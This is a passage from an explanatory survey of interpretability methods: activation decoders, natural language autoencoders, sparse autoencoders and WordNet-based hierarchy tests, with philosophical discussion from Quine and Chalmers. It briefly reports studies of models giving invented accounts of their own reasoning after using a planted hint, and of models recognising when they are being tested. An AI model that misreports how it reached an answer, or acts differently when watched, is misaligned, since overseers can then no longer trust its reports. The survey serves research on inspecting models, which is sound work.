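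This comparison worked well for a mistake in arithmetic. Llama often answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which would be correct if the numbers were dates and "greater" meant "later". When the decoder was asked what non-numerical concepts the model was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30 percent of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90 percent of cases. An earlier study, by four of the same researchers and two others, had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error, so there is also evidence from an intervention that reading the numbers as dates helps cause it.

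The evidence is weaker in another example. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned "legal or formal contexts". That label also covers periods and references to future events, so the concept may have been active for reasons unrelated to the law. Even an accurate label may not state the distinction that matters. When Llama assumed a user was male, for example, the labels of the relevant concepts referred to the names Jeff and Luis.

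The limit of 16 concepts also made the decoder perform worse in one test. Huang and colleagues asked Llama for very large prime numbers and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, its answers tended to describe a clever, made-up mathematical method. The decoder was much better at reporting the hint, and it did best when the team removed the limit, but this also removed the short list of concepts that an inspector could have checked.

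### Readers that need no question

An oracle helps only if the inspector knows what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that does without questions. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

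‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V(h) is its description and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. A description can support a good reconstruction only if it carries much of the information in the activation. The trained pairs accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in activations.

The method helped diagnose a problem that would have been hard to phrase as a question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began and before any obvious cue in the prompt. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

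The team also edited a description to test whether what it described affected the model's output. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then had the reconstructor convert the original and edited descriptions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the edit worked only about half the time. This is good evidence that the model had planned the rhyme, but it doesn't confirm everything else in the description, which also mentioned phrases that were not in the prompt.

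Such inventions are common. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that when Anthropic's reader for Opus 4.6 made claims about a text, they were plausible 64 percent of the time for themes, 28 percent for named entities and 24 percent for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely more on themes, and on claims that recur in the descriptions of neighboring words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that interpretability should provide verifiable explanations of internal states. An inspector can check a claim about a text against the text itself, but has no similar record for checking a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

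The forum post also reports a test of whether accurate reconstruction guarantees accurate descriptions. Before the main training, Anthropic's method teaches the verbalizer to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a text. The experimenters trained one verbalizer this way and another on guesses they had told Claude to make false. They measured both before and after the main training.

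| Claude's guesses | Variation explained, before → after | Plausible claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 61% → 70% | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 33% → 68% | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The two readers reconstructed almost equally well, although nearly everything the second one wrote was implausible. This may be because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word carries much of the information. The reconstructor may also have learned to use the false claims as a code, since they varied with the text in a regular way. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and even its normal reader was far less accurate than Anthropic's. It still shows that good reconstruction does not establish that a description is true.

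Researchers disagree about how training affects these errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, however, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased. They slowed the increase by having the reconstructor model the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single best guess. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This improved accuracy substantially, but applying the same rewards throughout training made the descriptions vague.

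Their changes did not help with the important task of telling whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. This requires knowing what the model would have done without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information of this kind. They cite earlier research in which several methods of reading activations, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behavior.

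### Quine's rabbit

A reader's descriptions could always be consistent and never mention anything absent from the text, and still leave open what their words refer to. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that even perfect agreement about when to use a word doesn't settle this. He imagined a linguist learning an unknown language from its speakers' behavior alone. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

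The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to work out which of the speaker's phrases means "the same as". Someone who takes "gavagai" to mean a rabbit part can translate that phrase as "part of the same animal as", and the speaker's answers will still fit. Quine concluded that rival translations of a whole language could fit everything its speakers do and still differ on what its words refer to.

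This problem is easy to overlook because ChatGPT answers in English. Köhler and Neuhaus could read "shadow" in its ordinary sense, but an inspector also wants to know whether a model divides up the world as English speakers do. The same problem arises with a model that describes activations in English. It learns to write "rabbit" for activations that come from text about rabbits, but all such text is also about things made of rabbit parts.

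In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) contrasts Quine's project of interpretation from behavior alone with one that David Lewis proposed in 1974. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what happens in his brain, and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody knows that much about a person, but researchers can record nearly everything a neural network computes. Chalmers describes two common principles for deciding what an internal state represents: information, or what the state correlates with, and use, or what it leads the system to do. Probes provide evidence about what a state correlates with, and interventions provide evidence about how the system uses it.

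Evidence from inside a model can rule out some interpretations. The internal state that Anthropic's team edited might have represented the animal or only the word "rabbit", and either would explain why the rhyme changed. Researchers could check whether the same state appears when the model reads about rabbits in French, and whether editing it changes the model's answers about what rabbits eat. If both happened, the state would be more likely to represent the animal.

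Rabbit parts are much harder to rule out. If a value inside the network rises by one for each rabbit in a story, it looks like a count of rabbits, but it could also be read as a count of complete sets of rabbit parts. Further measurements will not distinguish between these readings as long as an interpreter may reinterpret every connected state in the same way. Most people would choose "rabbit" because it is simpler, and an inspector can usually accept that choice because both readings predict the same behavior.

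Interpretations that agree on one test but differ on another matter more in practice. Chalmers discusses experiments in which researchers edited a model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as if it believed the tower was there. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

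### Chalmers's proposal for a log of thoughts

Chalmers argues that inspectors need more than a list of active concepts. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Inspectors also need to know the system's attitude to a proposition, because believing that a war has started is very different from having the goal of starting one. He therefore proposes propositional interpretability, which aims to identify these attitudes, such as beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that records the most important ones over time. His example for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgment with 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

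One objection is that AI systems have no minds, and so no beliefs or desires to record. Chalmers replies that a log can record broader kinds of states that don't require a mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, whether or not it believes or wants anything.

Another objection is that what a state refers to may depend on the world outside the system. Many philosophers hold that "water" refers to H₂O because that is the liquid around the people who use the word. On a planet where a different liquid looked the same, people in the same internal state would refer to that liquid instead. If these philosophers are right, even a complete record of a network's computation would not determine what its states refer to. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the system's surroundings, or writing log entries that depend less on them,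 such as "the clear liquid around here". He also allows that a system may represent propositions that no human language can express, in which case the log would need a new notation.

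## Sparse autoencoders: extracting a list of concepts from a trained model

To keep the kind of thought log Chalmers proposed, researchers would first have to find the model's concepts. The best-known method for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each of the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Unlike the probes used on Othello networks, an SAE doesn't require researchers to specify what to look for, so it can find unexpected categories. However, two SAEs trained on the same model often produce different dictionaries, and researchers disagree about whether there is a single correct one.

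### Activations as sums of concepts

The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which can be written as

f(x) = Az(x)

Here x is an input, such as a text, and f(x) is the model's activation for it. A is a table with one column for each concept, and each column is that concept's direction. z(x) is a list of scores for how strongly each concept is present. Multiplying them out gives

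f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + …

For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", the scores above zero might include those for tennis, Djokovic, Nadal and England. Researchers can record f(x) but don't know A or z(x), and many combinations of the two would give the same activations. To narrow these down, they assume that z(x) is sparse, meaning that nearly all the scores are zero for any one input.

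An SAE has two layers. For an activation h, the first layer, the encoder, gives each direction a score

zᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is a list of learned weights and bᵢ is a learned number that raises or lowers the score. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its score and adds up the results, plus a constant, to get a reconstruction ĥ. If every direction has length one, training reduces the average of

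‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the scores, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The earlier example of a layer with two numbers and three topics shows why the penalty is needed. Chess points along (1, 0), cooking along (−0.5, 0.87) and tax law along (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose a researcher has activations from many texts, each about one topic, but doesn't know the topics. The table compares two possible dictionaries on a chess text, with λ = 0.1.

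| Directions in the dictionary | Reconstruction of (1, 0) | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three topic directions | 1 × (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 |
| (0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −0.87), each halfway between two topics | 1 × (0.5, 0.87) + 1 × (0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0.2 |

Both dictionaries perfectly reconstruct the activation, as well as the activations for cooking and tax law, so only the sparsity penalty favors the directions that match the topics.

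The penalty also makes the SAE understate how strongly concepts are present. If the chess score fell from 1 to 0.95, the error would rise to 0.0025 but the penalty would fall to 0.095, for a slightly lower total of 0.0975. A common variant called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k highest scores for each input.

A more serious side effect appears when many texts are about both chess and cooking. Their activation is (0.5, 0.87), and reconstructing it exactly from the topic directions requires two scores of 1, for a penalty of 0.2. A fourth direction pointing along (0.5, 0.87) would need only one score of 1, for a penalty of 0.1. If the SAE has room for a fourth direction, the penalty therefore favors adding "chess and cooking" to its dictionary, although the network has only three concepts.

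### Labeling features and steering with them

A trained SAE produces numbered directions without names. Researchers usually call these directions features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. Language models now do most of this labeling. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. One copy of GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". Another copy uses the description to predict which of 100 further texts activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score. Half of the 100 texts activate the feature, so guessing would score about 0.5.

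As with a probe, a high score doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Researchers test this by steering the model: they raise or lower the feature's score during a computation and observe the output. If raising a feature labeled "sarcasm" makes replies more sarcastic, that is evidence that the feature has the causal role its label suggests. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether steering with it will change the model's behavior.

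### The features of Claude 3 Sonnet

SAEs first succeeded on small models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They recorded activations halfway through the network, where they expected to find abstract concepts, and trained dictionaries of three sizes. Many features were "dead", meaning none of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) activated them.

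| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any one token. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others for neuroscience, transit infrastructure, sarcasm and errors in code. Many features were active for the same concept in different languages. Some also responded to pictures, although the SAEs had been trained only on activations from text. Some responded to both examples and discussions of a thing, such as code with a security flaw and a general discussion of security flaws. These patterns are useful evidence about the model's implicit ontology because they show which inputs the model treats as similar.

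Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well a feature's label matched the text that activated the feature. They also tested how changing a feature's activation affected the model's output. When they raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge.

They also found features related to deception, flattery and the pursuit of power, but warned against reading too much into them. A model needs a concept of lying to understand a novel, so having a feature for lying is not evidence that the model lies.

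The dictionaries were incomplete. Their reconstructions left up to 35 percent of the variation in activations unexplained, and including rarer concepts required larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured the model's computations.

### How laboratories regard the method in late 2026

The work on Claude 3 Sonnet raised hopes of a complete inventory of a model's concepts, but the leading laboratories have since turned to other goals. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering to work directly on practical safety problems. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the team had spent most of 2024 investigating SAEs. He also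 described a study of models that recognize when someone is testing them, in which attempts at near-complete understanding did not help, but taking the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts did.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had shifted toward work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. One difficulty with SAEs, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that trained researchers have to interpret their outputs.

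SAEs nevertheless remain in use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 call them "a valuable tool" and describe a new version that works on whole turns of a conversation. Alternatives now include the English descriptions discussed in the previous section and the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts in a model's middle layers. The October 2026 *Circuits Updates* describe an improved J-lens.

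Some researchers reject the approach. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and that most individual neurons can be understood directly. In one older image model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the model's design, 99 to 100 percent of them were. If this holds generally, researchers could study neurons directly instead of extracting a dictionary. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that a sparse feature may help reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit of the computation. They instead build named concepts into a model during training.

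### Different seeds, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a single correct list would have to be unique, complete, and made of atomic features, which can't be split into simpler ones. They call such features canonical.

The simplest way to test for uniqueness is to run the method twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed for the random numbers that training starts from. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A feature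 counted as shared if it had the same partner whether features were matched by encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees) in both cases. Unrelated directions in hundreds or thousands of dimensions are usually close to right angles, so a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

The two runs shared 42 percent of their features in dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 percent in dictionaries of 131,000 features for the larger Llama 3 8B. When the team trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

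Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 for accuracy. The feature paired with it in the other SAE activated on characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. An inspector who trained only that other SAE would have missed the legal category.

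The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. It was also higher for SAEs trained with a penalty than for TopK ones. Earlier studies of small dictionaries trained with a penalty had found over 90 percent of features in common. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than an exhaustive list of the features a model uses.

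In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked which features fail to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and counted how many of the other SAEs contained a match for each feature. On average, a feature had a match in about 75 percent of them, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

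Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less than half as often and tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable features.

The unstable features were more than noise, however, because together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Only the individual directions within it changed, much as two surveyors could map the same field with grids at different angles. In such a region, an inspector may be able to identify a group of related distinctions but not the single directions the network uses.

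### Larger dictionaries split features

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries are complete by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Features that improved the reconstruction had captured something the smaller dictionary lacked, while those that made it worse overlapped with a similar feature already there, so the same information was counted twice.

They found both kinds. They compared two dictionaries for GPT-2, and 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger one had no close match among the 768 in the smaller. One of these was active for the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and they found the same pattern with still larger dictionaries.

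Other features in larger dictionaries were more specific versions of features in smaller ones, which is called feature splitting. In earlier work, for example, a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, had split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. A good taxonomy has both general and specific categories, but the general feature can disappear when the specific ones appear, leaving the inspector with no feature for base64 as a whole.

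Leask and colleagues also found features that combined several simpler ones. Their explanation is similar to the "chess and cooking" example. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have an entry for each of these six concepts, so describing a blue square would take two entries. A larger one could have an entry for each of the nine combinations, so the same description would take only one. Using one entry instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty, even though the larger dictionary contains no new concepts and has no separate entry for blue.

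To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 directions and used about four of them to describe each feature. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, so the components usually made sense. But they accounted for only about 55 percent of the variation in the original feature directions, so they missed much of what distinguishes one feature from another.

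Even if a feature can be broken down into parts, the network may not build it from them. A direction for Einstein might point partly toward scientists because the two appear in similar texts, and the network could still use it as a unit. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two models, did not test very large dictionaries, and recommended choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

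### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can tell a good dictionary from a bad one. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE with room for 3,200 features each. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types accounted for 71 percent of the variation, but three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all among the most common. TopK found 43 percent, and 99.9 percent when all the directions were equally common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right features.

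Nobody knows the right features for a real model, so the team compared ordinary SAEs with baselines whose training was restricted. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder's weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The table gives the main results, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

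| Test | Ordinary SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept, such as sentiment, from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test replaces some of the feature scores for a city such as Paris with those for Tokyo. An edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still treats French as the language spoken there. A handicapped dictionary does as well on this test as an ordinary one, which is worrying because such edits are supposed to show that features have a causal role.

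The soft-frozen directions were not very random, which may partly explain the results. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. With fully random directions, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to about 0.6, though identifying concepts was hardly affected. Among tens of thousands of features, a few are likely to match any given concept by chance. The editing test also involves learning which features to swap, so it may find a useful combination even if no single feature means much. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs".

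### The case for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest argument that there is one list to find. They assume that f(x) = Az(x) holds exactly, with M directions in total and at most K active for any input. They also assume that the directions differ enough that the scores can be recovered from the activation. The three topics in two dimensions would fail this condition if texts could mix topics, because the three directions sum to zero.

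Their uniqueness theorem applies when the inputs are varied enough. Any dictionary with the same M and K is then the same list in a different order. A larger dictionary can't make the descriptions shorter, and a smaller one must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs.

They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word each time, but to describe a tree on its own, that person needs a second word and has to write "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The vocabulary is now as large as it would be with "tree" and "sidewalk", but describing a lone tree takes two words instead of one. As the situations become more varied, the separate words become the better choice.

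In the theorem, "varied enough" means that concepts appear in many combinations and vary in strength independently. The blue square example, in which a longer list gave shorter descriptions, is consistent with the theorem because one direction can represent both blueness and squareness exactly only if they always appear in the same proportion. If the proportion varies, describing blue squares exactly with one direction each requires a different direction for each proportion, and no finite list can include them all. A real SAE needs only an approximate description, so it can still benefit from adding the combination.

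Real dictionaries are also too small to hold every concept, and their training data favor some concepts over others. Peng and colleagues' second main result, the recovery principle, covers this case. It states that a good dictionary of limited size will contain the atomic features that are most common in its training data, and that a larger one will contain more of them. More precisely, a dictionary of size m recovers feature i if

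pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs in which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features less common than the m-th, and C is a constant. The guarantee is weak. If the share falls with the square of a feature's rank, for example, a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed only about ten times as many atomic features. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than the guarantee requires.

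The theory could also explain feature splitting. Suppose a network has atomic features for pets, dogs and cats. A dictionary with room for one feature learns a mixture that is active for all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no feature is active for pets in general. With room for three, it can learn all three atomic features separately. A general feature that disappears as dictionaries grow should therefore return when they grow further. Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words starting with "a". But the pattern disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries more active features per input, so splitting may result mainly from setting that limit too low.

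### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues verified their theorems with Lean, a proof-checking program, so the open question is whether real models satisfy the assumptions. They tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and the open model llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that other programs can use to search for similar texts. They trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of 90 million texts, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

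If the recovery principle is right, features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. For dictionaries of 4,096 features, 73 percent of the directions in the Gemini model and 69 percent in the Nemotron model had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionaries. When the team instead matched features by which texts activated them, the figures were 60 and 66 percent. More common features were more likely to reappear, as the theory predicts.

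Dictionaries trained on different texts should also overlap, because some concepts are common everywhere. In one pair of SAEs, the first was trained on datasets built from Wikipedia and the second on datasets that were not. Across such pairs, between 26 and 59 percent of directions matched. With principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, at most 15 percent matched, and usually almost none did. The overlap between SAEs is therefore unlikely to come only from similarities between the texts.

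These results conflict less with those of Paulo and Belrose than the percentages suggest. About 70 percent of 4,096 features is roughly 2,900, or only about 2 percent of the largest dictionary. Paulo and Belrose compared whole dictionaries of 131,000 features and found that they shared about 39,000. Both results are consistent with common features being stable and many rare ones being unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. According to the recovery principle, the number of stable features should grow with the dictionary even if their share of it falls.

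The evidence against a single list therefore doesn't rule one out. It shows that ordinary training doesn't reliably find the same complete dictionary, but this could be because the dictionaries were too small, the number of active features was wrong, or training stopped at a poor solution. The recovery principle applies only to dictionaries whose error is close to the best possible. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on artificial data left 29 percent of the variation unexplained, although a perfect dictionary of the same size existed. Their artificial data were also unusually crowded, with 20 directions active in 100 dimensions, whereas Peng and colleagues allowed 32 to 128 active directions in more than 3,000 dimensions.

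The evidence for atomic features also has gaps. A stable core of common features doesn't show that the rest of the dictionary would stabilize if researchers kept enlarging it. Someone inspecting a model for a rare but dangerous concept would depend on those less common features. Peng and colleagues studied only embedding models and suggest testing the theory on other kinds of activation. A model that predicts the next word may organize concepts differently from one built to compare texts.

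A feature could also be stable because it reflects a pattern in the texts, whether or not the model uses it. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs produced plausible-looking features even from language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Peng and colleagues compare directions and activations, but they don't test how changing a feature affects a model's behavior.

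*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a test of whether matched features from SAEs trained with different seeds have the same effect on the model's output. Researchers remove each feature in a pair and compare the effects. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. A pair can fail even when its features point in nearly the same direction, and it isn't yet known whether two features that pass would get the same label.

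## WordNet: a hand-built taxonomy looked for inside neural networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of features, but an ontology also includes relations between its concepts, such as the subsumption that organizes a taxonomy. To find out whether a trained network organizes its concepts this way, researchers need a taxonomy for comparison, and many use WordNet.

WordNet is a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller and his colleagues started at Princeton University in the 1980s. It groups synonyms into sets called synsets, each with a single meaning, so "pool" appears in one synset for a body of water and in another for a game similar to billiards. Each noun synset links to a more general one, forming chains such as owl, bird, animal and organism.

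WordNet has also shaped what many networks learn. ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, uses some 22,000 of WordNet's noun synsets as its categories. Researchers searched the web for pictures of each one and paid online workers to check the results. A smaller version with 1,000 categories became a standard training set for image classifiers.

### What critics found in the labels

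Anyone can read ImageNet's labels, and this led to public criticism in 2019. In *Excavating AI*, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen examined its categories for people. The categories included many insults, as well as "kleptomaniac" and "hypocrite", which nobody can recognize from a photograph. One picture of a child in sunglasses was in a category for failures and losers. A related website let people upload selfies and see which of these labels a trained classifier gave them.

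Members of ImageNet's own team then reviewed its person categories in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang et al., 2020). They marked 1,593 of the 2,832 categories, or 56 percent, as unsafe because the label was offensive in itself or could be in some contexts. They also collected ratings of how easily each of the other 1,239 brings a picture to mind, and only 158 scored high enough to count as visual. They traced part of the problem to WordNet, whose vocabulary had not been updated to reflect changes in what people find offensive.

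The critics could object to these categories without examining a network, which is a major advantage of readable labels. But deleting a label doesn't show what a trained network learned from it. A photograph can't show a habit of stealing, so a network that outputs "kleptomaniac" must rely on something else, such as clothing, age or skin color, and the label doesn't reveal which. A network trained on the repaired data may still make the same distinction if it helps with other categories. Many image classifiers never used the deleted labels, because they were trained on the 1,000-category version, whose only categories for people are scuba diver, groom and baseball player.

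### A geometric test for hierarchy

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) works out what a hierarchy should look like at the last step of a language model's computation. The model has a fixed vector (a list of numbers) for each word in its vocabulary. It multiplies this vector with its final activation, just as researchers do to score a direction, to get the word's score, s. The word's probability is proportional to eˢ, so if two words' scores rise by the same amount, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

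Suppose that the model has a vector for "animal", and a researcher adds it to the final activation. Animal words should become more likely, but "dog" should not gain on "eagle", or the vector would represent something narrower than "animal". Every animal word must therefore get the same score from the animal vector, and all other words should get zero. A small example in two dimensions meets these conditions:

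| Word | Word's vector | Score from "animal" (1, 0) | Score from "mammal" (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| eagle | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| oak | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" leaves (0, 1), which is at right angles to "animal". Park and colleagues proved that, whenever such vectors exist, the vector for a more specific concept equals its parent's vector plus one at right angles to the parent's. The difference between two siblings, such as mammals and birds, is also at right angles to their parent.

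They tested this on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, using the 593 noun and 364 verb synsets that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, counting the words of their descendants. They first whitened the word vectors, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. Then, for each synset, they used some of its words to find a vector that gave those words nearly equal scores and separated them from the rest of the vocabulary.

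In theory, words in the category should score 1 after rescaling and other words 0. For most noun categories, the category words that the team had held back averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0. The pattern disappeared when the team shuffled the vectors among the words. In slides for a talk with the same title, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) report that the similarity between two categories' vectors reflects how close the categories are in WordNet.

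### Right angles without meaning

Right angles are weak evidence. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the procedure from an earlier version of the study to five nonsense categories, each filled with unrelated objects, and found the same right angles. It found them again with the random word vectors of an untrained model. Words for joy also came out unrelated to sadness, although one might expect them to point in the opposite direction.

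One reason is that unrelated directions in a large space are usually nearly at right angles. Their typical cosine is about 1/√n in n dimensions, or 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B. Whitening pushes the word vectors further apart. Suppose three whitened word vectors, a, b and c, each have length one and are at right angles to each other. Represent a made-up category of all three words by their average, (a + b + c)/3, and a subcategory containing only the first word by a. The dot product of the average with a is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The difference between a and the average is therefore at right angles to the average, as predicted, even though the category is meaningless.

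The words that Park and colleagues held back when finding the vectors are better evidence. In the invented category, a vector based only on a and b would give c a score of zero, so it could not identify c as a member. Gemma's vectors for real categories do identify held-back members, so the words in a WordNet category must have something in common in the model.

The hierarchy found in language models may come from which words occur together. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) measured how often pairs of words appear near each other in text, compared with chance. On average, this association fell roughly exponentially with the distance between the words in WordNet.

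A small example shows how this can produce a hierarchy. Suppose that "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" each have an association of 1 with themselves, 0.4 with the other word in their branch and 0.1 with the words in the other branch. To measure the strength of a contrast, take one word, add its associations with the words on its own side and subtract those with the words on the other side:

- plants versus animals: 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2
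- flower versus tree: 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

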